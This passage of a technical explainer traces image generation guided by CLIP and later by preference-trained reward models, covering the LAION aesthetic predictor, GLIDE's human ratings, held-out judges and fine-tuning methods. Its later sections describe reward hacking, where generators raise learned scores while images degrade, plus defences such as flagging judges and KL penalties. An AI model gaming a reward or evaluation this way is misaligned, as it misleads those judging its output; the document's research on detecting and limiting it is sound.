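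$$\min_{w,b}\sum_i\big(w\cdot f(x_i)+b-r_i\big)^2$$

3. **Predict.** The score of a new image is $a(x)=w\cdot f(x)+b$.

CLIP stays fixed, so only 769 parameters need fitting. Schuhmann (2022) reports in *LAION-Aesthetics* that the first version needed just 5,000 ratings.

The predictor takes no text, but it resembles a prompt modifier because both use the dot product of the image embedding with a direction. Adding "trending on artstation" to a prompt adds $f(x)\cdot(g'-g)$ to the CLIP score, and the predictor computes $f(x)\cdot w$. Users found $g'-g$ by trying out phrases, while Schuhmann fitted $w$ to ratings. The predictor can use only what the embedding contains, so if the embedding barely reflects an animal's fifth leg, the predictor can hardly lower the picture's score for it.

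For the second version, Schuhmann combined three datasets. Taylor and colleagues describe them as follows:

| Dataset | Images | Average ratings per image | Raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA) | 255,530 photographs | 210 | Users of an online photo competition |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 generated images | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 images from the web | 1.48 | 18 AI enthusiasts |

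LAION-Logos was meant to teach the predictor to tell attractive lettering from unattractive. Schuhmann describes the model's output as people's answer to "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?", but voters in the photo competition judged how good a photograph was for a set theme. Themes such as fear drew lower scores. The training also used only each photograph's average rating, which hid any disagreement among the voters.

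Schuhmann also tried more complex models, and some predicted the ratings slightly more accurately. Although the model was meant to replace judgment by eye, he chose the linear one because its ranking of LAION-5B's images looked best to him. This may have been reasonable, since a model that fits the ratings best may rank other images worse, and most images on the web are neither competition photographs nor AI art.

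### Guiding and filtering with the predictor

Since $a(x)$ is differentiable, a notebook can add it to the CLIP score with a weight $\lambda$ and follow the gradient of $s(x,c)+\lambda\,a(x)$. This adds almost no computation if ViT-L/14 already guides the run. The added term has the same weaknesses as the encoder, because a pattern too faint to see can move the embedding towards $w$ as easily as towards a text. A large $\lambda$ also makes all pictures look more alike, since $w$ is the same for every prompt.

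Filtering puts less pressure on the predictor because it only selects from existing images. Schuhmann scored the 2.37 billion images in LAION-5B with English captions and published subsets by score. About 600 million images, a quarter of the total, scored at least 5. Twelve million scored at least 6, and 625,000, or one in 3,800, scored at least 6.5. The scores have no fixed meaning, though. LAION's page for the first version lists 120 million images with scores above 7.

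The developers of Stable Diffusion trained its first version on the subset with scores of 5 or higher. CLIP had already filtered those images, because LAION kept only pairs whose CLIP score exceeded a threshold between 0.26 and 0.28, depending on the language. Buschek and Thorp found that raising the threshold by 0.01 would have removed about 937 million pairs, or 16 percent of the total. The pairs with the highest CLIP scores mostly show pictures that contain the words of their captions. CLIP's tendency to give high scores to images containing written words therefore affected Stable Diffusion's training data, even though Stable Diffusion did not need CLIP's gradient to generate images.

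Taylor and colleagues tested which images the second predictor scores highly by running it on two art collections. Of 214 pictures by Édouard Cortès, who painted realistic street scenes, 208 scored at least 6.5, compared with one of 762 by Picasso. At the Metropolitan Museum, none of the 6,191 images from the department for the arts of Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas reached 6, though three from the separate Egyptian art department did. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026), an audit of four image scorers, cites their conclusion that the predictor is closer to "a measure of photorealism" than to one of aesthetic quality. This may be because about 60 percent of the training images were competition photographs.

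The threshold of 5 used for Stable Diffusion was lower. Most of Picasso's pictures, with a median score of 5.51, would have passed it, but most of the abstract paintings, with a median of 4.94, would have failed.

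## Measuring the results: CLIP score against human judgment

Comparing two methods can take thousands of pictures, so in 2021 researchers often used CLIP to judge them. They reported the average CLIP score or CLIP R-precision, the share of images for which the correct caption gets the highest CLIP score out of a set. But if a method has optimized the CLIP score, a high value can mean either a good match or an adversarial image.

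The GLIDE paper (Nichol et al., 2021) contains the period's most informative test of whether CLIP scores match human judgment. It compares images made by the same diffusion model with CLIP guidance and with classifier-free guidance, which uses no separate model to steer the image, using both CLIP scores and human ratings.

### A CLIP model for noisy images

Unlike the notebook authors, Nichol and colleagues had the resources to train new CLIP models on noisy images. A noised CLIP has an image encoder $f(x_t,t)$ that takes the noisy image $x_t$ and the step number $t$. Training uses the original CLIP objective but first adds noise to every image according to the diffusion model's schedule. The version in the main experiment worked on 64-by-64-pixel images. Half of its training data came from CLIP's original dataset and half from DALL-E's.

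The guidance formula is that of classifier guidance, with CLIP's dot product in place of the classifier's log-probability:

$$\hat\mu(x_t\mid c)=\mu(x_t\mid c)+s\,\Sigma(x_t\mid c)\,\nabla_{x_t}\big(f(x_t,t)\cdot g(c)\big)$$

Because the encoder takes $x_t$ directly, the gradient passes back through CLIP alone, and the program needs neither cutouts nor smoothness penalties. GLIDE's generator also differed from those in the notebooks. It was a 3.5-billion-parameter diffusion model trained with captions, so its mean $\mu$ already depended on the text $c$, and it could follow a prompt without CLIP guidance.

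Nichol and colleagues suspected that the public CLIP models guide diffusion badly because they never learned to recognize the noisy or blurry images that occur during sampling. Blur is probably the more relevant problem in Crowson's method, where CLIP mostly receives blurred estimates. Nichol's team compared a popular Crowson notebook with a simpler program, in which a smaller noised CLIP guided OpenAI's 64-pixel ImageNet model at a fixed scale of 15. The ImageNet model requires a class label, so the program gave it a random one at every step. GLIDE's upsampler, a second diffusion model, then enlarged the results to 256 pixels. The team judged these pictures at least as good as the notebook's, although the program used no augmentations.

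The setups differed in more than CLIP, however. The notebook used a different diffusion model, and GLIDE's upsampler was trained on captions, so it may have improved the match to the text while adding detail. Nobody rated the images, either. A cleaner test would keep the diffusion model and sampler fixed and replace only CLIP.

### Steering without an outside judge

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, describe how to guide a diffusion model with its own predictions. (They had presented a short version at a workshop in 2021, in time for GLIDE.) During training, the program replaces some of the captions, 20 percent in GLIDE's case, with an empty text $\varnothing$. The same network thus learns to predict the noise both with and without a caption. At each sampling step, the program runs the network both ways and exaggerates the difference:

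$$\hat\epsilon(x_t\mid c)=\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid\varnothing)+s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid\varnothing)\big)$$

A scale of 1 gives the ordinary prediction for the caption. If the network predicts 0.20 for one noise value without the caption and 0.30 with it, a scale of 3 gives 0.50. Each step takes two passes through the diffusion network but no backward pass.

The difference in the formula acts like the gradient of a classifier that nobody had to train. By Bayes' rule, $\log p(c\mid x_t)$ equals $\log p(x_t\mid c)-\log p(x_t)$ plus a term that doesn't depend on the image. The two noise predictions approximate the gradients of these two logarithms, apart from a common factor, so

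$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(c\mid x_t)\approx-\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid\varnothing)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

With unlimited capacity and data, a noised CLIP's score divided by the temperature would equal $\log p(x_t\mid c)-\log p(x_t)$ plus a constant, and CLIP guidance would push the image in the same direction as classifier-free guidance. Real networks differ because their training corrects different errors. A diffusion model's loss measures the error in the predicted noise at every pixel, and the sampler follows that prediction directly. CLIP's loss measures only how well the scores separate right captions from wrong ones, so training doesn't remove meaningless patterns from the gradient as long as the scores are correct.

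Ho and Salimans had a similar worry about classifier guidance. FID and the Inception score both rely on a trained classifier. The Inception score is higher when that classifier labels each image confidently and the images cover many categories. Following another classifier's gradient might improve both measures by fooling the network that computes them, so Ho and Salimans tested whether guidance without a classifier could do as well. On ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, a guidance scale of 1.3 improved FID from 7.27 to 2.43, compared with 2.97 for Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier guidance. A scale of 5 raised the Inception score from 82 to 421 but worsened FID to 21.5. Since good values are possible without following a classifier's gradient, the earlier gains are less suspicious, though fooling the metric may still have contributed to them.

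### CLIP's ranking and people's choices

Nichol and colleagues generated images for COCO captions at a range of guidance scales. Classifier-free guidance gave better trade-offs than CLIP guidance between FID and Inception score, and between precision and recall. At the same FID, however, CLIP guidance reached much higher CLIP scores. The researchers suspected that it was finding adversarial images that scored well without matching the captions better.

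They then showed people pairs of images and asked which looked more photorealistic or which fitted the caption better. A tie counted as half a win for each image. Votes first determined the best of the tested guidance scales for each method, which was 2.0 for CLIP guidance and 3.0 for classifier-free guidance. The final comparison used these scales, so it was fair to CLIP guidance. It collected 1,000 votes on photorealism and 1,000 on the match to the caption.

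The researchers converted the votes into Elo scores, a rating system from chess. If two methods have scores $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$, the expected share of wins for method $i$ is

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(\sigma_j-\sigma_i)/400}}$$

(The paper prints the exponent with the opposite sign, which would give winners the lower scores.)

| Guidance | Photorealism | Match to the caption |
| --- | --- | --- |
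| None | −88.6 | −106.2 |
| CLIP | −73.2 | 29.3 |
| Classifier-free | 82.7 | 110.9 |

By this formula, people prefer classifier-free guidance to CLIP guidance in about 71 percent of comparisons on photorealism and 62 percent on match to the caption. They ranked the methods in the opposite order from CLIP, even on caption match, which the CLIP score is supposed to measure.

The scores came from the public ViT-B/16 CLIP model, while a separate noised CLIP model had guided the images. So the gains that people didn't agree with had carried over from one CLIP model to another, unlike CLIPDraw's high scores without augmentations. One likely reason is that a diffusion model filters out most of the fine patterns that only one network responds to, leaving errors that CLIP models share, such as high scores for written words. If so, Nichol and colleagues' term "adversarial examples" fits these images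 only loosely. The votes show only that the CLIP score ranked the methods wrongly, so they can't settle whether this explanation is right.

Training on noisy images didn't make CLIP's gradient safe to follow. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, a 2022 paper, added adversarial training to a classifier trained on noisy images. On CIFAR-10, this robust classifier gave a better FID than the ordinary noise-trained one at every guidance scale, but the differences were small. The diffusion model scored 7.67 without guidance, 7.65 with the ordinary classifier at a scale of 0.25, and 7.58 with the robust one at its best scale.

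### A judge that helped with half the task

CLIP guidance improved on no guidance mainly in how well images matched the caption. Its score there rose 135.5 points, 62 percent of the gain from classifier-free guidance and enough to win about 69 percent of comparisons with unguided images. Its photorealism score rose only 15.4 points, 9 percent of the gain from classifier-free guidance. If the 1,000 votes were spread evenly over the three pairs of methods, a lead that small could be due to chance.

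This pattern fits CLIP's training objective, which rewarded matching images to captions and had no term for realism. CLIP's gradient provided useful information about the caption even to a model already trained on captions. Guidance from CLIP can therefore improve images while the CLIP score remains a bad measure of the improvement, because the score counts errors along with useful gains.

The comparison with DALL-E supports the same conclusion, although there CLIP only ranked finished samples. Without ranking, people preferred GLIDE's image to DALL-E's 83 percent of the time for matching the caption and 91 percent for photorealism. When CLIP selected DALL-E's best samples, GLIDE's share fell to 71 percent for the caption but only to 89 percent for photorealism. At a lower sampling temperature, which makes DALL-E's output less random, ranking cut GLIDE's share for the caption from 80 to 69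 percent, while its share for photorealism rose from 84 to 87 percent. In both cases, selecting samples with CLIP made DALL-E's pictures fit their captions better but hardly changed how real they looked.

### Why VQGAN+CLIP won a different survey

Crowson and colleagues also asked people to rate images, and got results that seem to contradict OpenAI's. Their raters scored how well each picture matched its prompt, from 1 to 5. VQGAN+CLIP came first by a wide margin, and CLIP-guided GLIDE beat the classifier-free version:

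| System | Average over 12 prompts | Range over the prompts | Picture shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VQGAN+CLIP | 4.6 | 3.8 to 5.0 | First result |
| GLIDE, CLIP guidance | 3.3 | 1.8 to 5.0 | Best of five |
| minDALL-E | 2.7 | 1.3 to 3.7 | Best of five |
| GLIDE, classifier-free guidance | 2.3 | 1.2 to 4.0 | Best of five |

VQGAN+CLIP had the highest rating for 11 of the 12 prompts, even though the researchers used a selection that favored its rivals. Its average lead over CLIP-guided GLIDE was 1.3 points, with a standard error of about 0.3 across the prompts, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper doesn't report how many people took part.

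The prompts explain much of the lead. Crowson and colleagues chose them based on their experience with such models, although they say they didn't know in advance how the models would handle these ones. The paper's example prompts, apparently the same twelve, include "sketch of a 3D printer by Leonardo da Vinci" and "pickled eggs, tempera on wood". Eleven name a medium, an artist or a style, and the twelfth is "effervescent hope". None specifies a photograph, whereas the COCO captions in OpenAI's test describe ordinary photographs.

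Raters were also instructed to rate a poor picture that matched the text above a good picture that didn't. In a separate set of examples, GLIDE generated realistic rice fields for a prompt requesting rice farming by Hokusai. Crowson and colleagues rated these images low because they had nothing in common with Hokusai's art. Such images could win a vote on photorealism, but that wasn't the aim of Crowson and colleagues. VQGAN+CLIP had come last on realism in the survey for Blended Diffusion.

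Finally, the two surveys tested different versions of GLIDE. OpenAI had refused Crowson's team access to the full model, so they used the small public one, which has a 300-million-parameter diffusion model and was trained on data from which OpenAI had removed images of people. The smaller size alone reduced quality. When OpenAI trained a model of this size on the full data and used classifier-free guidance with both models, people preferred the large one in about 65 percent of comparisons on photorealism and 60 percent on match to the caption. Filtering the data weakened the small model further, making it clearly worse at combining unusual concepts, such as a hedgehog and a calculator. Crowson's team therefore showed that their program beat the public version of GLIDE, and their paper's claim of a win over "DALL-E and GLIDE" in general is too broad.

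The difference in training data may also explain why CLIP guidance beat classifier-free guidance on the small model. Classifier-free guidance can only strengthen what the diffusion model has learned about a caption. If the model has learned little about Leonardo's sketches, its predictions with and without his name hardly differ, and multiplying a small, unreliable difference by three doesn't help. CLIP can supply some of the missing knowledge. The noised CLIP that OpenAI released with the small model was also trained on a filtered version of the original CLIP's data. OpenAI's safety tests found a similar effect with the public CLIP, which was trained on unfiltered images. With its guidance, the small model produced some recognizable facial expressions, even though its own training data lacked people.

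CLIP guidance helps most when the generator has learned less than CLIP about how images match text. GLIDE's large model was trained on the captioned images used to train DALL-E, and it needed CLIP less than the small model or a VQGAN did.

### FuseDream's scores on COCO

Liu and colleagues tested FuseDream with automatic measurements on COCO captions, without human ratings of the images. The last two columns extend the earlier caption-picking test to FuseDream and show the percentage of correct picks.

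| Images | Inception score | FID (lower is better) | CLIP picks | Older network picks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real photographs | 34.9 | 6.1 | 82.8 | 68.6 |
| Big Sleep | 13.3 | 66.5 | 91.9 | 28.8 |
| FuseDream, 5 codes mixed | 34.3 | 21.2 | 96.4 | 65.6 |
| FuseDream, 10 codes mixed | 34.7 | 21.9 | 98.5 | 66.1 |

Big Sleep scores almost as well as FuseDream when measured by CLIP's picks. When measured by the older network's picks, FuseDream comes close to photographs and Big Sleep is far behind. The older network's ranking is more believable because it matches both FID and Liu and colleagues' sample pictures. FuseDream's methods were a large improvement, but the CLIP measure barely showed it because Big Sleep had already scored 91.9 percent, which left little room for a higher score.

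Mixing ten starting codes instead of five gave the optimizer more freedom. The score measured with CLIP rose by 2 percentage points. The score measured with the older network rose by only half a point, which is less than the variation between repeated measurements, and FID got slightly worse. Most of the extra gain on CLIP therefore probably didn't come from images matching the text better.

FuseDream's Inception score is nearly that of photographs and almost twice DALL-E's 17.9. But the classifier used to calculate the score learned the same ImageNet categories as BigGAN, which must help FuseDream because it uses BigGAN. Liu and colleagues describe FuseDream's FID as the lowest, which is true only of the systems in their table. The GLIDE paper lists lower FIDs of 9.33 for XMC-GAN, which was trained on COCO, and 12.24 for GLIDE, which wasn't, though the test procedures may differ slightly.

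### Judges that took no part in the optimization

A simple model shows why scores from the optimized CLIP, or from a close relative, come out too high. Write each judge's score as the true quality of the match plus an error:

$$s_A(x)=q(x)+e_A(x),\qquad s_B(x)=q(x)+e_B(x)$$

An optimizer that maximizes $s_A$ raises both $q$ and $e_A$, since it doesn't distinguish between them. Suppose judge A's score rises by 10 points, of which 4 are real and 6 are error. If judge B's errors are of similar size and have a correlation of 0.5 with A's, B's score will rise by about $4+0.5\times6=7$. It would rise by only 4 if the two judges' errors were unrelated. Evaluating with a held-out second CLIP model therefore removes part of the inflation, and how much depends on how differently the two models err.

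Jain, Mildenhall and colleagues (2021) measured this effect with three-dimensional objects in *Zero-Shot Text-Guided Object Generation with Dream Fields*. Their program stores an object in a small neural network that returns a colour and a density for every point in space. At each iteration it renders the object from a random direction, scores the rendering against a caption, and adjusts the network's weights. With too few constraints, the optimization filled the space in front of the camera with half-transparent debris that received high CLIP scores but did not satisfy people.

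Jain and colleagues rendered each finished object from a camera height that the optimizer hadn't used, then counted how often an image-text model matched the render to the object's original caption. They tested every combination of guiding model and scoring model, using the same three models in both roles. Two were CLIP models, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, trained on the same 400 million image-text pairs. The third was LiT, a Google model trained on 3.6 billion pairs. The table gives the percentage of correct matches for COCO captions.

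| Images | Judge: CLIP B/32 | Judge: CLIP B/16 | Judge: LiT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real photographs | 77.1 | 79.1 | 75.2 |
| Objects guided by CLIP B/32 | 86.6 | 74.2 | 42.8 |
| Objects guided by CLIP B/16 | 59.8 | 93.5 | 35.6 |
| Objects guided by LiT | 59.5 | 66.7 | 88.9 |

Each model picked the right caption more often for objects it had guided than for real photographs, but less often for objects another model had guided. CLIP B/16 picked the right caption for 93.5 percent of the objects it had guided. For the same objects, the other CLIP model was right 59.8 percent of the time and LiT 35.6 percent. The three models did about equally well on photographs, so LiT's low score wasn't due to being worse at picking captions in general.

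LiT's percentages may still be too low. The program optimized the objects on renderings of 168 by 168 pixels, and LiT takes larger images than CLIP does, so missing detail could lower their scores more with LiT. Objects guided by LiT scored fairly well with both CLIP models used for evaluation.

A scoring model related to the guiding model can also hide differences between methods. Scored with CLIP B/32, objects guided by CLIP B/16 and by LiT did about equally well, at 59.8 and 59.5 percent. Judging by eye, Jain and colleagues found that LiT gave the most detailed shapes and textures. They suggest that the CLIP-guided objects may have had an advantage because CLIP B/32 was trained on the same data as CLIP B/16. Longer runs and larger renderings raised the LiT score to 68.3 percent.

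Jain and colleagues also tracked the scores over very long runs, with LiT as the guide and CLIP B/32 as the held-out judge. The loss being minimized kept improving for up to ten times the usual length, so it couldn't be used alone to decide when to stop. The judge's share of correct picks peaked somewhere between 5,000 and 10,000 iterations and then fell. Objects kept gaining detail after that point, but some of it was unrealistic, such as floating text. The researchers therefore stopped at 10,000 iterations in their measured experiments.

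Later work on 3D objects had the same problem. *DreamFusion* (2022), which steers the object with a diffusion model instead of CLIP, reports CLIP R-precision but warns that methods which optimize CLIP have an "unfair advantage" on it. In *TextMesh* (2023), for example, CLIP-Mesh, which optimizes CLIP, scored 99 to 100 percent on 35 prompts with three different CLIP models as judges, while DreamFusion scored 94 to 97. Agreement among three CLIP models is weak evidence that CLIP-Mesh matched the prompts better.

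CLIP R-precision was more useful for evaluating methods that hadn't optimized for CLIP scores. *A Quantitative Evaluation of Score Distillation Sampling Based Text-to-3D* (2024) compared DreamFusion-style text-to-3D methods, which get their gradient from a diffusion model, and found that CLIP R-precision correlated well with human ratings.

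## From CLIP guidance to preference-trained reward models

In 2022, the generators that had needed CLIP guidance lost their importance because people could use, and even download, diffusion models trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images. These diffusion models didn't need a separate model to score images during sampling. Within a year, though, researchers were again optimizing for scores from learned models, this time ones trained on people's choices between images.

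### Putting the text into the generator

The downloadable models used latent diffusion, which Robin Rombach, Andreas Blattmann and colleagues published in December 2021. The group included all three makers of VQGAN. Latent diffusion removes noise from a compressed grid instead of from pixels, and a decoder turns the finished grid into an image. Stable Diffusion compresses a 512 by 512 colour image into a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers per position, so its diffusion network handles 16,384 numbers instead of 786,432.

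The prompt enters that network through cross-attention. A text encoder turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors, one per word piece. At many layers, each grid position $i$ computes a query $q_i$, each word piece $j$ supplies a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$, and position $i$ receives

$$\sum_j a_{ij}v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_m e^{q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query. A position where a boat is taking shape can thus draw mostly on the word "boat". Training adjusts the queries, keys and values so that the caption helps predict the noise. By the time someone types a prompt, the network has already learned how text relates to images, and no outside model has to score the picture.

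Classifier-free guidance takes much less computation than CLIP guidance. A Disco Diffusion picture at the later default settings took 48,000 CLIP evaluations, with backward passes. Stable Diffusion with classifier-free guidance and 50 steps takes 100 forward passes through its diffusion network and encodes the prompt only once.

DALL-E 2, which OpenAI presented in April 2022, made CLIP's embedding an input to the generator. One model predicts a CLIP image embedding from the caption, and a diffusion model generates an image from that embedding. VQGAN+CLIP had also searched for an image to match an embedding, but its optimizer could produce any image that CLIP mapped close to the target embedding. DALL-E 2's diffusion model learned from real images which pictures usually go with which embeddings. DALL-E 2 still inherited some of CLIP's weaknesses, and OpenAI's researchers found it worse than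 GLIDE at giving the right colours to the right objects, for example in a prompt for a red cube on top of a blue one.

### CLIP as an optional extra

The first version of Stable Diffusion uses the frozen text encoder from CLIP's ViT-L/14 and was trained on images selected partly by their CLIP scores. Some users also guided image generation with CLIP's gradient, as earlier systems had. Stability AI offered CLIP guidance as a setting in its web service, and Hugging Face's Diffusers library includes a community-written program for it.

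Since CLIP can't score a latent grid, the program first decodes the denoised estimate $\hat z_0$ into pixels. *RadAG* (2026) gives the general formula, with $D$ for the decoder and $R$ for any differentiable judge:

$$g=\nabla_{z_t}R\big(D(\hat z_0),c\big)$$

This gradient has to pass back through the scoring model, the decoder and every block of the diffusion network at each step, which uses up much of the computing time that latent diffusion had saved. The benefit was probably small, because Stable Diffusion already used classifier-free guidance, which had improved a large caption-trained model more than CLIP guidance did in the GLIDE tests.

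### Judges trained on people's choices

ImageReward, PickScore and the Human Preference Score (HPS), all from 2023, are preference-trained reward models. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) describes PickScore and HPSv2, the second version of HPS, as CLIP models trained further on human preferences. ImageReward builds on BLIP, another image-text model.

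The training data consist of comparisons. For a prompt $c$, someone has preferred image $x_w$ to image $x_l$, and the usual loss is

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(r(x_w,c)-r(x_l,c)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

where $r$ is the model's score. If the preferred image scores 1 point higher, the model gives that choice a probability of 73 percent.

CLIP was trained to match images with their captions, and the incorrect matches usually paired an image with a caption about something else. A preference-trained reward model learns from comparisons between images made for the same prompt, where people may prefer one because it is sharper or because its subject has the right number of hands. This training can therefore teach the model about image quality, which CLIP's loss had no term for.

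The reward model's score is still differentiable, and only differences between scores affect the training loss. Adding a separate constant for each prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so scores for different prompts need not be comparable. The reward model also learns only from images that people have compared, which seldom include the odd images that an optimizer can produce.

### Fine-tuning the generator or its starting noise

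Some methods follow the new judge's gradient into the generator's weights. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, write the common objective as

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb E_{c,x_T}\big[r(x_0(x_T,c;\theta),c)\big]$$

where $x_T$ is the starting noise, $x_0$ the finished image and $\theta$ the generator's weights. DRaFT, a method from 2023, runs the gradient back through the sampling steps, or only through the last few to save memory. Users pay for the optimization once and can then generate any number of images at the normal speed.

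ReNO, from 2024, keeps the generator's weights fixed and adjusts the starting noise for each image. It uses the same loop as VQGAN+CLIP, with a better generator and better scoring models. Its generators need only one step to produce an image, so the gradient passes through the network once per iteration.

Many recent studies use reinforcement learning instead, which needs the judge's scores but not its gradient. In the common variant GRPO, the program generates a group of images for one prompt and computes each image's advantage:

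$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

It then makes images with positive advantages more likely. Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify trivial differences. Scores of 0.801, 0.800 and 0.799 give advantages of about 1.2, 0 and −1.2, the same as scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Adam had a similar effect in VQGAN+CLIP, where a weak gradient could move a latent value as far as a strong one.

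### Rising scores and falling quality

All of these methods can raise the score while making the images look worse to people, a problem researchers now call reward hacking. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports that during training on HPSv2, the score kept rising even though the images became severely oversaturated around step 160.

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, a text-to-image model with one billion parameters, separately on three rewards for about 3,000 steps each. The rewards came from HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, and a language model fine-tuned to check whether an image fits its prompt. Each run mainly improved the kind of score it was trained on. Training on HPS produced vivid colours but weakened the match to the prompt. Training on either of the other two led to simple scenes with the object in the middle and lowered aesthetic scores. In every run, the researchers found distorted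 objects, duplicated limbs and merged bodies, such as a person with a bear's head.

Their own results on the WISE benchmark, which rates consistency, realism and aesthetics, are less negative. The original model scored 0.36 for realism, and the models trained on a single judge scored 0.41 to 0.48. Training on an imperfect judge can evidently improve a model and introduce defects at the same time, as CLIP guidance did with GLIDE.

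The amount of optimization also matters. Kim and Sim fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with four gradient methods. They write that DRaFT and a similar method, AlignProp, lowered the scores from other reward models, but in their results ImageReward rose with all four methods. PickScore fell slightly in three of the eight comparisons, with the largest drop from 20.55 to 20.21. These losses are mild, but PickScore and ImageReward may not be able to detect the damage.

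Hong and colleagues tested whether such judges can detect it. They collected 202 pairs of images for the same prompts, one with visible structural defects and one without, and checked which image each judge scored higher. The accuracy counts a tie as half:

| Judge | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| LAION's aesthetic predictor | 42% |
| HPS | 53% |
| Grounding DINO | 58% |
| ImageReward | 68% |
| Judge built to detect defects | 80% |

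HPS did barely better than chance, and the aesthetic predictor did worse. Training HPS on people's choices had not fixed CLIP's weakness at detecting bad arrangements. The judge in the last row is a general vision-language model whose instruction the researchers refined automatically, using about 200 example images. Adding this judge to the HPS training raised WISE realism from 0.45 to 0.58 and lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55.

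The defects have changed since 2021. An image of a dog altered to score as a cat looked almost unchanged, whereas recent failures are usually visible. *NormGuard* (2026) lists over-sharpening, colour bias and unnatural lighting as typical results of optimizing PickScore or HPS. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) shows late-stage images that had drifted towards animation or contained people who didn't belong. These failures are harder to attribute to meaningless pixel patterns, and they occur even with reinforcement learning, which never uses the reward model's gradient.

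### Several judges at once

Combining reward models helped only partly. When Hong and colleagues trained with HPS and Grounding DINO together, scores improved more steadily and the overall WISE score was 0.38, compared with 0.36 and 0.33 when each was used alone. But the colours were still oversaturated and the structural defects remained. Ensembles of CLIP models were limited in the same way because their members shared errors.

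A second judge may be more useful as a warning. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on one score and used two others, ImageReward and LAION's aesthetic predictor, to look for suspicious images. Their measure is

$$U(x)=w(\tilde R(x))-\tfrac12\big[w(\hat R_1(x))+w(\hat R_2(x))\big]$$

where $w$ is the share of the batch that the image beats on a given score, $\tilde R$ is the score being optimized, and $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ are the other two. If an image beats 90 percent of the batch on the optimized score but only 20 and 30 percent on the others, $U$ is 0.65. The program applies a penalty only to the images with the highest values, about 10 percent of the total.

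Adding the two judges to the objective, each with a weight of 0.1, made the main score rise much more slowly. Using them to flag images instead avoided this slowdown. The results were good, but the method combines several changes, so flagging may not be the only reason.

### Changing the image before scoring it

The notebooks' random crops have a close relative in Kim and Sim's work, which treats reward hacking as an adversarial attack. Where the notebooks averaged the score over many random changes, Kim and Sim make a single change $\delta$, chosen to lower the score:

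$$\delta=-\rho\,\frac{\nabla_x r(x,c)}{\|\nabla_x r(x,c)\|}$$

The program then follows the judge's gradient at $x+\delta$. For small $\rho$,

$$r(x+\delta,c)\approx r(x,c)-\rho\,\|\nabla_x r(x,c)\|$$

so an image on a narrow peak, where a tiny change costs many points, loses more than an image on a broad one. The method changes the generator's weights in the same way before it generates the image. Neither change requires retraining the judge.

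On HPSv2's test prompts, this raised AlignProp's score on the judge used in training from 24.9 to 32.0. PickScore rose from 20.2 to 21.5 and ImageReward from 0.03 to 0.53. With DRaFT the gains were smaller but went the same way. That the optimized score itself rose is interesting, because a defence against reward hacking could be expected to lower it. Averaging over altered copies hadn't lowered the final score in FuseDream's search for a cat either. (For a fourth method, DRTune, the table and the text disagree about the ImageReward result, so that number is best left aside.)

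Kim and Sim also found that PickScore fell as the judge became more sensitive to small changes, with a correlation of −0.80. But they measured this over a training run, and any two quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate strongly. The human study had only 17 participants, which the researchers call too few for definite conclusions.

The lesson about augmentation seems to carry over, though the newer method differs from random crops. Kim and Sim mention averaging over random noise as an alternative but choose a single step for efficiency.

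### What a strong generator can't prevent

Today's generators are far better than the ImageNet model in Crowson's notebook, and a better generator still helps. *Inference-Time Search Using Side Information for Diffusion-Based Image Reconstruction* (2025), a paper on restoring damaged images, notes that gradients from neural networks carry the networks' adversarial weaknesses, and that diffusion sampling partly compensates for them. This benefit was clearest with many sampling steps, around 1,000.

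But a strong generator can still score well with a natural-looking image that doesn't match the prompt. *Are we really tilting?* (2026) shows this with FLUX.1-dev, a generator with 12 billion parameters. With a crude reward for the brightness of one region, ordinary guidance removed the welder specified in the prompt. With a similarly crude reward for the amount of blue, the artist or the candles disappeared. With ImageReward as the reward, the generator left out the split diorama specified in the prompt. A damped form of guidance kept more of the requested content in these examples.

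Fine-tuning weakens the safeguard further, because a strong generator protects against a flawed reward only if the reward can't change the generator's weights. In CLIP-guided diffusion those weights stayed fixed, so each sampling step could pull the image back towards natural ones. He and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render written text, with a text-recognition score as the reward, and got noisy images with blurry backgrounds. The score from HPSv3, a newer preference model not used in the training, fell from 9.70 to 8.11. In another run, on GenEval, a test of object counts, colours and positions, it fell to 6.73.

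### Penalties for leaving the original model

The usual remedy is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the fine-tuned model's images differ in distribution from the original model's. With weight $\beta$, the best possible distribution is

$$p^*(x)=\frac1Z\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{\tilde R(x)/\beta}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's distribution and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For $\beta=0.01$, a score 0.1 higher makes an image $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as probable, if the original model was equally likely to produce both. In practice, training stops long before it reaches this distribution.

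The formula also shows that the penalty can't reverse the judge's error when two images are equally likely under the original model. If the judge scores the worse image higher, that image ends up more likely at every value of $\beta$, and a larger $\beta$ only narrows the gap.

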